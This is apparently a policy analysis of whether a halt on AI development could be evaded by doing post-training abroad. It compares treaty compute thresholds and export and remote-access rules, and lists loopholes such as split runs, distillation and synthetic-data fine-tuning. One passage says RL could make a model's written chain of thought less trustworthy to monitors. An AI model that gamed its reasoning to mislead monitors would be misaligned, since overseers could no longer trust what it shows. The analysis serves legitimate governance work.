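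Shen and colleagues warn that their percentages describe chess and aren't predictions for language models. Chess needs only 81 different tokens and no knowledge of the world, and every puzzle has one correct solution. The largest amount of computation they considered was 10^21 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used. A government therefore can't use the best share of 28% in these models to determine what the share would be at the frontier.

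Even the upward trend in the share of computation best spent on RL is uncertain. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse a much simpler system in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* and find that, as total computation grows, this share can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Their model does show how a base model could impose a hard limit. In pretraining, the system learns which features of its input to keep and discards the rest. Fine-tuning and RL can then use only the features it kept, however long they continue. The lowest error they can reach is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving that error takes four times as much data.

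This limit follows from the assumption that later training leaves those features unchanged. Cursor adjusted all of Composer 2's parameters during RL, so its training could change the features too. In practice RL tends to make small changes, which may be why the chess results look somewhat like a limit of this kind. But the mathematics doesn't prove that a real base model has such a limit.

Better prediction also isn't the same as greater capability, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 showed. The chess formula is consistent with this, since it compares base models that have had the same amount of RL. A developer with an older base model could still end up with a more capable model than a competitor that had a better base model but did less post-training.

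### Abilities that depend on pretraining

The ability to solve problems without writing out the steps seems especially hard to improve without a new base model. Reasoning models usually write these steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also measures how well models do without them. This ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning within a single pass through the network has improved exponentially, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause.

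A model that can do more in each forward pass needs fewer tokens to solve a problem, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. The developer abroad could teach its model to write longer and better reasoning, but would probably find it hard to improve what the model can do in a single pass. OpenAI's progress in pretraining since early 2026 suggests that competitors who are free to pretrain would pull ahead in this respect.

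This limit could make the developer's model easier to supervise, because monitors can read the reasoning it has to write out. But OpenAI also finds that RL can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought when asked to. Years of RL on the same base model might therefore make the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, even if the model still depended on it.

Breadth of knowledge may be another weak point. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord compares how much information a model can learn from in each phase of training. In pretraining, each token gives up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once the model can guess most of the text. In RL scored only by success or failure, a whole attempt gives at most one bit, which is at most a millionth of a bit per token if the agent writes a million tokens.

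Ord suspects that RL therefore produces deep skill in the fields a developer trains on and much less improvement elsewhere. Pretraining on the whole internet, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. Results from Cheng and colleagues give Ord's view some support. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen and Gemma models both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better while the other got worse.

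The calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* acknowledges several ways around it. Developers can give partial credit, and one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. Cursor also gave Composer 2.5 hints at the points where it went wrong, which provide more to learn from than a single score. OpenAI's broad gains between GPT-4o and GPT-5 show that post-training can improve a model in many fields.

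### What one base model permits

How much a developer could gain abroad depends heavily on how much RL its model has already had. The hypothetical developer has only just finished pretraining, so it has yet to make nearly all the gains that take little computation. At Ord's rate, raising RL a thousandfold, from 0.01% of pretraining computation to 10%, would add about 45 points to a mid-range benchmark score while increasing total training computation by only a tenth. A developer that had already used several times as much computation on RL as on pretraining, as Cursor apparently has, would need an enormous site for its next tenfold increase in RL.

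After the easiest gains, the developer could still improve the model through better training methods, longer attempts at tasks and training environments for new fields. It would have to find these improvements itself or learn of them from others, so progress would depend more on research than on renting chips.

Continued pretraining could loosen the limit set by the base model, because it improves prediction without starting a new model. Whether a halt allows continued pretraining could therefore matter more in the long run than whether it allows RL. But continued pretraining can't easily make a model much larger or give it a new design, and training on a narrow subject can damage the model's other skills, as the Shenzhen team found.

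The second half of the third claim, that large gains would continue without a new base model, is therefore likely true for the first rounds of post-training but doubtful after that. None of these studies kept training a frontier-size base model until it stopped improving, so there is no good estimate of how long the gains would last.

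## Which halts would cover post-training

Where post-training takes place matters only if the halt's terms cover it. Only some designs do, so this half of the fourth claim is true only of those halts. The run worked out earlier is a good test case. It applies reinforcement learning (RL) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro using 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the computation used in pretraining. That would take about 1,900 H100s 60 days.

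A government could write the limit in at least five ways:

- A ban on new pretraining stops developers from starting new base models and permits all later training.
- A per-run threshold forbids any single training run above a set number of FLOP.
- A cumulative threshold adds the base model's FLOP to those of all later training and limits the total.
- A post-training limit sets a separate, lower number of FLOP for training that starts from an existing model.
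- A resource cap limits how much of a developer's computing can go to research, or how fast a group of connected chips can be.

### Bans on pretraining and per-run thresholds

A ban on new pretraining would allow both the test run and RL a hundred times larger. The nearest real example is Anthropic's voluntary postponement of one pretraining run by at least six weeks while its research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

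Most proposals for international agreements use a threshold on training computation instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds as low as 10^21 FLOP, from the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and as high as 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. Runs above the threshold usually face oversight rather than a ban. If a halt did ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, the test run would still be allowed because it falls 3% below the limit, even though it improves a model whose pretraining took nearly ten times the limit. With a limit of 10^25, the developer could use as much computation for RL as it had used for pretraining.

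Scholefield and colleagues also note that some researchers would count only the computation used in pretraining, while others would include post-training and even the computation a model uses to answer questions. If only pretraining counts, the test run adds nothing to the total, and no compute threshold would cover it. If a halt limits "training compute" without defining it, people could dispute whether post-training is included.

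Even a text that plainly includes RL needs a rule for whether generating rollouts counts as training. A developer could argue that it is just running the model. If this argument were accepted, the counted compute would fall by a quarter (2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter for each token), and the sites that generate the rollouts, which may have most of the chips, would fall outside the halt.

### The draft agreement's limit on post-training

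The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits need permission. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't claim the higher limit by describing further next-token training on an old base model as pretraining.

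The general limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues don't expect models trained below the limit to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve.

The lower limit is for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A government can't stop people from using those models, but it can stop large modifications because they take a lot of chips. The threshold for needing permission, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a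 model's capabilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

The test run is almost ten times the post-training limit, so the draft would ban it. At 10% utilisation, roughly 195 H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 60 days. Renting them at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $560,000.

Much smaller runs have been important, however. Even at 19% utilisation, which is high for RL, the 147,000 H800-hours that went into DeepSeek's R1 come to just under 10^23 FLOP. R1-Zero's RL used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the draft's threshold for requiring permission. The draft's ban would not have stopped the training that produced R1.

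The permission system might have stopped some post-training. Before a post-training run of between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. The run can use only methods from an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

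This system also helps with a gap in the draft, which limits each run but has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could split the test run into ten parts of 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP and do them one after another. Inspectors would see the pattern and could refuse the second part. A halt that copied the 10^23 FLOP limit but left out the inspectors would have no way to stop this.

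The draft does prevent another way of lowering the count, which is to treat an operation on shorter, less exact numbers as only part of a normal one. Developers must count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. DeepSeek's use of four-bit numbers in V4's rollouts would therefore not lower the count.

### How other proposals treat post-training

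Most other proposals have no such limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for governing AI through control of its hardware, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a strict limit on post-training. Four of the eight are mainly about verification and give no thresholds at all, so they say little about how their authors would treat post-training. The other four set these limits:

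| Proposal | Training banned above | Permission, licence or registration from | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Counted in the model's total |

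*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for any modification, whatever its size, that makes a model more capable. This would cover both the test run and the much smaller R1. But a regulator would have to decide before the training whether it will increase capability, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can make that kind of prediction reliably. The regulator might therefore have to treat all RL on coding, mathematics or agent tasks as increasing capability.

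### Counting the base model and everything after it

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out the most thorough way of counting the computation behind a model. It includes every computation that could have changed the model's output. A fine-tuned model's total is the base model's total plus the computation used for fine-tuning and for preparing the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", the total includes the teacher's training. Experiments that people looked at and discarded don't count.

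The same logic also covers computation that simpler counts miss, such as training a reward model, a separate model that grades answers during RL. Epoch AI notes that existing rules overlook reward models entirely, even though their quality affects how much RL can achieve.

Under this method, V4-Pro would have a total of about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP after the test run. That is about 1% of Aguirre's limit of 10^27, so the run would be legal. The developer would have to register it, because the total is above 10^25.

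A lower cumulative limit could sharply restrict post-training, because a developer could use only the compute left under the limit after the model's earlier training. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, V4-Pro would have only 3 × 10^23 FLOP left after pretraining, less than a third of the test run's compute. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, pretraining alone would exceed the limit, and even brief fine-tuning would be illegal. A cumulative limit therefore restricts post-training most for the largest base models, such as the hypothetical developer's, and leaves more room for RL on an older, smaller model.

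Adding the phases together also treats every FLOP as equally useful. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, though o1 also thinks for longer before it answers. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining, so it would have raised a cumulative count by less than 10%. A separate post-training limit fits this evidence better, because it can be stricter about the computation that adds more capability per FLOP.

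Existing laws also count later training, but they impose duties on developers rather than ordering them to stop. Scholefield and colleagues report that the EU AI Act applies its "systemic risk" rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the Act's count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by models), which President Biden's now-defunct executive order left out. The test run would take V4-Pro from just below the EU threshold to just above it.

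Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For V4-Pro, that would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times what the test run used. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and RL in the total. V4-Pro's total after the test run would be about a tenth of that threshold. A government could use either method of counting for a halt, but it would have to set much lower thresholds.

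### Caps on research computing and chip speed

In November 2026, several researchers proposed limiting a company's research instead of its individual runs. Under the plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company logs everything its chips do, including the type of work, the model and the data. Independent auditors check the log, and the company reduces the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), presenting the plan for the AI Futures Project, also consider a cap of 15%.

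Under this design, regulators don't have to decide which phase a run belongs to, because pretraining, RL and the experiments before them all use up the same allowance. But the design slows research without banning any particular run. A company with a million H100 equivalents, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could still use 150,000 of them for research under a 15% cap, and the test run needs 1,900. The company would probably prioritize post-training over less urgent work.

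Such a cap also depends on auditors knowing about all of the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that companies could get around almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. A rented site abroad could hold such chips. Even an audit that looked honest might miss the test run. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, it would be 60,000 chips out of a million, more than 30 times what the run needs.

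*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a variant of this design, with a hard cap on the total computing used for research and a progressive tax below it. An absolute cap is harder to escape than a percentage cap, under which a company can do more research by buying more chips for its customers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers another variant, which would stop companies from using their newest models for AI research until some months had passed. That rule would allow the test run and only delay the use of the resulting model in research.

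A government could also limit the combined speed of a group of chips. The test site's 1,900 H100s have a combined peak of 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues set a hard limit of 10^19, about 10,000 H100s, and require a licence from 10^17, about 100. Aguirre would use security features built into the hardware to make chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second need regular permission to keep running.

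Such rules are hard to apply to RL because a developer can spread its chips over several sites. The test run's largest cluster, the trainer's 380 to 950 H100s, would stay just under 10^18 FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues address this by defining a cluster to include chips in different places if they work together over a network. They would require any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of speed or memory to be in a declared and monitored facility.

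With the limits that these proposals suggest, only two of the designs would ban the test run:

| Halt | Limit | How much of the test run counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new pretraining | No new base models | None | Allowed |
| Per-run threshold | 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^23 | Allowed, narrowly |
| Cumulative threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 1.07 × 10^25, with the base model | Banned |
| Cumulative threshold | 10^27 FLOP | 1.07 × 10^25, with the base model | Allowed |
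| Post-training limit | 10^23 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Cap on research computing | 15% of the company's total | 0.2%, if it has a million H100s | Allowed |
| Speed limit | 10^19 FLOP per second | 1.9 × 10^18 | Allowed |

### Training that blurs the line

Continued pretraining is the most obvious problem for a ban on new pretraining, because a developer could train its old base model on trillions more tokens and call this an update. The draft treaty handles this much better because it limits the compute used for post-training. Continued pretraining of DeepSeek's V3.2 on 944 billion tokens took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice that limit. The draft would therefore ban it but allow training on the scale of R1.

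Developers could also mix the training phases so thoroughly that no boundary remains. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable form of RL is mathematically equivalent to next-token training on the model's own correct answers. Wrong answers get a weight of zero, and correct ones get a weight of one divided by the success rate, so if four of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts four times.

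The team used this method to train a small, 124-million-parameter model in one continuous process. Training began with ordinary text, added worked solutions to puzzles near the end of pretraining, and later combined both with the model's own successful attempts. The model solved more puzzles than one trained in separate stages with the same total computation. Nobody has shown this with a frontier model. But if developers adopt the method, a ban on "pretraining" will apply to a stage with no clear boundaries, whereas a limit on total FLOP will still work.

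A developer can do something close to RL in two separate jobs, by generating synthetic data and then fine-tuning the model on it. Suppose V4-Pro generates 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts, as in the test run, and the developer fine-tunes it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but this looks like ordinary use of a finished model. The fine-tuning takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the draft's post-training limit. The model would probably learn less than in RL, because all the attempts come from its old version, but the developer could repeat the process. A halt can prevent this by counting the compute used to generate training data, as the EU does.

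Distillation makes it unclear which computation counts toward the limit. The draft treats further training of an existing model as post-training, but a developer could train a new, smaller network to imitate that model. Because the new network didn't exist before the agreement, it seems to fall under the general limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the limit for post-training. Distillation can be very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training computation. Aguirre's method would add the original model's FLOP to the new network's. That works when one company owns both models, but a company that distills a competitor's closed model usually can't know how much computation went into it.

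Any limit on single runs would be hard to apply to DeepSeek's recipe for V4, which trains specialists separately and then trains a final model to imitate them. If a developer divided the test run's computation equally among ten specialists and a final model, each of the 11 runs would take 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under 10^23. The draft's inspectors would still have to approve each run, and they could ask what the specialists were for.

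Drafters could deal with most of these cases by combining two of the proposals. They could keep the low post-training limit of Scher and colleagues but apply it to the sum of all training since the halt began that contributed to a model, traced as Aguirre describes. Splitting a run, training specialists or passing skills through a teacher would then not change the total. None of the eight proposals does this. This rule would require developers to keep reliable records of where each model and dataset came from, and a developer could cheat by leaving things out.

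### The cost of a low limit

A low limit on post-training could also stop harmless work, including work that makes models safer. Companies would presumably keep serving their existing models during a halt. When users find a way around a model's safeguards, or the model behaves badly, companies usually fix the problem with more training. Researchers also fine-tune models to learn which dangerous abilities someone else could bring out in them.

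A limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow most of this. It is enough to fine-tune V4-Pro on about 340 billion tokens. A fine-tuning stage as large as R1's would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP on V4-Pro, which is below even the draft's permission line, and a typical business customer uses far less data. The draft's limit would mainly affect developers that want to do large RL runs or continued pretraining.

Smaller RL runs would be hard to stop with a compute limit if a government also wanted to halt those. R1-Zero's RL took only about twice as many FLOP as R1's fine-tuning on the same base model, which is too close for a limit to separate them reliably. A limit low enough to rule out another R1-Zero would also cover large but ordinary fine-tuning projects, so regulators would have to judge runs by their purpose.

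The limit would probably have to fall towards that level over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would take between about seven months and two years for a run of 10^22 FLOP to match what takes 10^23 FLOP today. The estimates are for training in general and may not hold for post-training alone. Scher and colleagues try to slow the decline by restricting research on better training methods, which has its own drawbacks.

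Exemptions could protect some of the useful work. Under the draft treaty, the technical body can exempt safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that it considers safe, even when the runs exceed the limits. The proposal for a cap on research computing also treats research that doesn't increase capabilities, such as safety research, separately. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for such research rises from 4% to 11%.

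Exemptions give developers a reason to describe their work as safety research, and the description may be partly true. A model that practises finding and repairing faults in software becomes more useful to defenders, but it also gets better at finding faults to attack. To settle such a case, inspectors would have to examine the tasks, the scoring and the finished model, because counting FLOP isn't enough. At a rented site abroad, they could do this only if the host country let them in.

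## Whether a move abroad escapes the home state's authority

A government whose halt covers post-training still has to enforce the ban at a site in another country. Its inspectors can't enter the site, but the developer's managers, money and most of its chips remain at home. The second half of the fourth claim, that the state's authority wouldn't reach the work, is therefore mostly false for a developer based in the United States. The government's main difficulty is detection, because a site used only for post-training can be small enough to go unnoticed.

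### Redwood Research's argument about a full departure

The full departure that Redwood Research describes has to include chips, staff, money and model weights. A company that kept renting from American cloud providers would still be within the US government's reach, because the government could give orders to those providers.

The president could block these moves under two existing laws. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict exports, including AI chips that a company ships abroad for its own use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that left all its chips behind would still be subject to IEEPA because it would have to deal with foreign banks and landlords.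 Neither law requires a vote in Congress, and people who break them can go to prison.

Redwood also thinks a company couldn't leave secretly. It would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and move millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Any bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too.

A company might instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood expects it to fall behind its competitors. Most of the computing power that frontier companies use is probably in the US. The US government could keep the company from buying new chips by threatening to cut off chipmakers' access to American equipment and software. The company would also lose its US investors and every international bank that wants to do business in America.

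This argument is persuasive about a full departure, although none of the precedents Redwood cites involves a president stopping an American company from leaving. It also depends on the president wanting to act. Redwood expects the political shock of a departure to ensure that he would, and compares it to the shock if the arms maker Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada.

### The same argument for post-training alone

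A developer that moves only post-training has to take far less across the border. The right-hand column below uses the earlier example, in which reinforcement learning (RL) on DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes a tenth as much computation as its pretraining did.

| | Whole company | Post-training only |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Millions | None, because the developer rents about 1,900 H100s abroad |
| Staff | Hundreds or thousands | A few, or none if the engineers log in remotely |
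| Money | The company's funds and accounts | About $5.5 million in rent, at $2 per chip-hour for 60 days |
| Intellectual property | Everything the company knows | A 1.6-terabyte parameter file, training software and environments |

Experiments before the final run could raise the rent as much as tenfold, but even $55 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

Redwood's premise about chips weakens the most, because the developer exports none and so a ban on shipping chips out of the US doesn't affect it. The premise about secrecy weakens nearly as much. The job needs no more chips than a smuggled batch would contain, and the developer doesn't have to smuggle them. Some people would still know about the job, including the engineers who run it and the provider that supplies the chips. Redwood points out that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared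 without any large training run. That clue is less useful here, since the developer did its pretraining legally before the halt. But if the developer released a much better version of the model during the halt, officials would ask where it was trained. To avoid that question, the developer would have to keep the new version to itself and give up the sales.

The president could still use IEEPA to forbid a company from paying rent for a foreign data centre, because the rent is a transaction with a foreign company. One legal doubt is that IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, while a halt would probably respond to a danger that American companies create. Redwood expects the law to cover frontier AI capabilities that fall outside US control. That description fits an overseas training site fairly well, but less well if the government considers the model equally dangerous wherever it runs.

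A developer that moves only post-training abroad keeps its American assets and stands to lose them if the government finds out. Those assets also matter when a whole company leaves the country, because it can't compete without them.

States often regulate what their own companies do abroad. A halt could forbid an American developer to train anywhere in the world, so the government may not need export or emergency powers. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the statute would have to say that it covers training abroad. It would also have to expressly include foreign subsidiaries and contractors that train on the developer's behalf. A sale of the base model to an independent foreign company would be harder to deal with. The government has no authority over the buyer once the sale is complete, so it would have to stop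 the model file from leaving the country.

### Control of the parameter file

The US government can restrict a model within days of its release, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and the Commerce Department issued an order restricting them that Friday, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order suspended access by any foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). Because the order was so broad, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

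The government loosened the restriction two weeks later, with a partial release on June 26 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days after that, the Commerce Department lifted the controls entirely, after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

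An order like this would seriously obstruct post-training abroad. The foreign owner of a rented data centre would have the parameters on its machines, and its technicians could probably access them. The developer would also have to take its foreign researchers off the project, including those working in California. Anthropic complied even though this meant losing all its customers for those models, which is good evidence that a large American company will obey a government order that names a specific model.

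The precedent is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Officials knew about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic was selling them. They could restrict an unreleased base model only if developers reported such models or a general rule covered any model above a certain size.

In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for AI model weights, 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. This was the closest thing the US had to a general rule, but the Commerce Department formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the June order probably didn't depend on that category. A government that wanted to keep base models at home during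 a halt would now have to issue another order like the one in June or write the control into the halt itself.

If a government announced a halt one week and restricted the export of weights the next, a developer could copy its base model abroad in the meantime without breaking any export rule. A 1.6-terabyte file takes about 21 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. The government could still order the company not to train the copy, but it would have lost the chance to keep others from getting the file. Export controls also wouldn't stop a developer that starts from an open-weight model.

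### Chinese developers' rented clusters

Chinese companies' training of AI models abroad shows how such an arrangement works and how a determined state can disrupt it, although the companies weren't defying their own government.

The trip to Malaysia in March 2025 is the simplest case. *中国AI大迁徙* (roughly "China's great AI migration"), a 2026 article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, retells it. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which might have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. Colleagues in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and testing the training program, because mistakes would be hard to fix from a foreign data centre.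 The engineers planned to bring back the trained model, a few hundred gigabytes of parameters.

The Malaysian site was slightly larger than the one in the V4-Pro example, and four people carried in everything it needed. Post-training would require carrying even less, since V4-Pro's parameter file is a fiftieth of the size of the engineers' data. But a developer that moves post-training abroad has to send out its most valuable file at the start, whereas the Malaysian project produced its valuable file only at the end and then brought it home.

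Companies soon stopped flying engineers out and instead had them log in from Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai to clusters in Southeast Asia or northern Europe. According to Huxiu, companies did pretraining abroad, where they could rent large groups of well-connected chips, and brought the finished weights home to serve customers. Post-training is easier to move than pretraining, so it could almost certainly be done the same way. From May 2025, an overseas subsidiary of ByteDance rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Glomfjord, in northern Norway. Huxiu also cites an estimate by the American think tank IFP that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would have remote access to computing equal to about a million H100s, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia.

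All this was legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The US first banned sales of these chips to China in October 2022 but didn't restrict rentals until November 2026, four years later. If a halt on AI development had a similar gap, governments might close it too late for the halt to matter.

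American pressure began to work before the rental rule existed. Huxiu, citing other reporting, says Oracle withdrew on November 4, 2026, from a five-year lease with the Chinese company Tencent because US officials objected. The lease was worth around $7 billion and covered about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. Huxiu also cites reporting that Nvidia had begun telling its cloud partners that at least 51% of the capacity in new contracts must go to customers outside China. If these reports are right, an American cloud company will give up a very large contract when officials object, and a developer trying to get around a halt would have little hope of renting from Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon, wherever their data centers are.

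### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on November 19. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts the duty on whoever supplies the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because of the parent-company test, renting through a foreign subsidiary, as ByteDance did in Norway, doesn't let a Chinese firm avoid the rule.

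The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after getting its chips. Data centres that served these customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips for commercial recommendation systems, which the Bureau doesn't regard as an equal threat to national security.

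Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

At 10% utilisation, 750 H100s would do about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days. That is 40% of the compute in the V4-Pro example, so the run would take five months instead of two. The same chips could have done all the post-training for DeepSeek's R1 in just over a week. But they would need between 8 and 23 years to give V4-Pro the same ratio of further training to pretraining that Cursor reports for Composer 2.5.

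The threshold therefore restricts pretraining much more than post-training. It limits the size of a site but not how long a customer may use it, so a patient developer could do a useful amount of RL with 750 H100s and never need a licence. In a year, 750 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Several sites together might reach the threshold, depending on how the Bureau interprets its rule. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Cursor's arrangement for Composer 2 is a difficult case because its clusters had no direct link to the trainer. They did work together on one model, which seems to be what the rule is meant to cover. But if each cluster belonged to a different company, the owners would not necessarily know about the others.

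### What would have to change to bind a US developer

The rule wouldn't affect an American company, because it applies only to customers from the listed places. A government could extend it to any company under a halt, wherever that company is based. The threshold would also have to fall to about 195 H100s, or three million units, to keep a 60-day run within the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose.

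A larger difficulty is that American developers already use chips abroad to serve customers. The present rule doesn't need to distinguish between uses, apart from recommendation systems, because the US is content for Chinese companies to rent no large clusters. A halt on training would probably let American companies keep serving their models, so a data centre operator would have to know whether a tenant was training or only answering requests. The clearest sign of training would be new parameters arriving every few minutes, which the owner of the machines could detect by checking.

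For an American developer, such a rule would mainly be a backup, because the US can give orders to the company directly. It regulates the owners of foreign data centres because it can't do that with Alibaba or ByteDance. Making data centres check their customers would still help detect violations. Foreign data centres must already find out who directly or indirectly owns the companies they serve, and Huxiu notes that the US may presume a supplier knew of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide this information. If the same duty covered companies under a halt, it would be much harder to rent 1,900 chips through a shell company.

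The method works only on chips made with American technology, and no redrafting would change that. A site using Huawei's Ascend chips, which can handle at least part of post-training, would keep its supply.

### Trump's threat against data centres abroad

At a news conference on November 20, the day after the remote-access rule took effect, President Trump proposed a much blunter restriction. He first said that the US would not allow companies to build data centres in other countries, then that they could but would pay a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump singled out a planned data centre in Finland that the administration would not allow. Trump said that China would otherwise "take all of them", and admitted that he had not told his own officials about the idea.

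The tax proposal appears to have gone no further by early December. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Trump didn't specify whether the administration would ask Congress or rely on existing powers. An outright ban might be easier to defend in court. Redwood Research considers a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs a poor guide to export bans, because tariffs are taxes and not absolute restrictions.

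The day before the president threatened to punish American companies for building in Malaysia, his administration made it comparatively easy for them to put chips there. Its rule, issued on Thursday, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions. It also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to Redwood, would have required American companies to keep at least half their computing at home. Bragg's article also raises the practical objection that companies often need data centres abroad for reliability and speed, and because some countries require data to stay within their borders.

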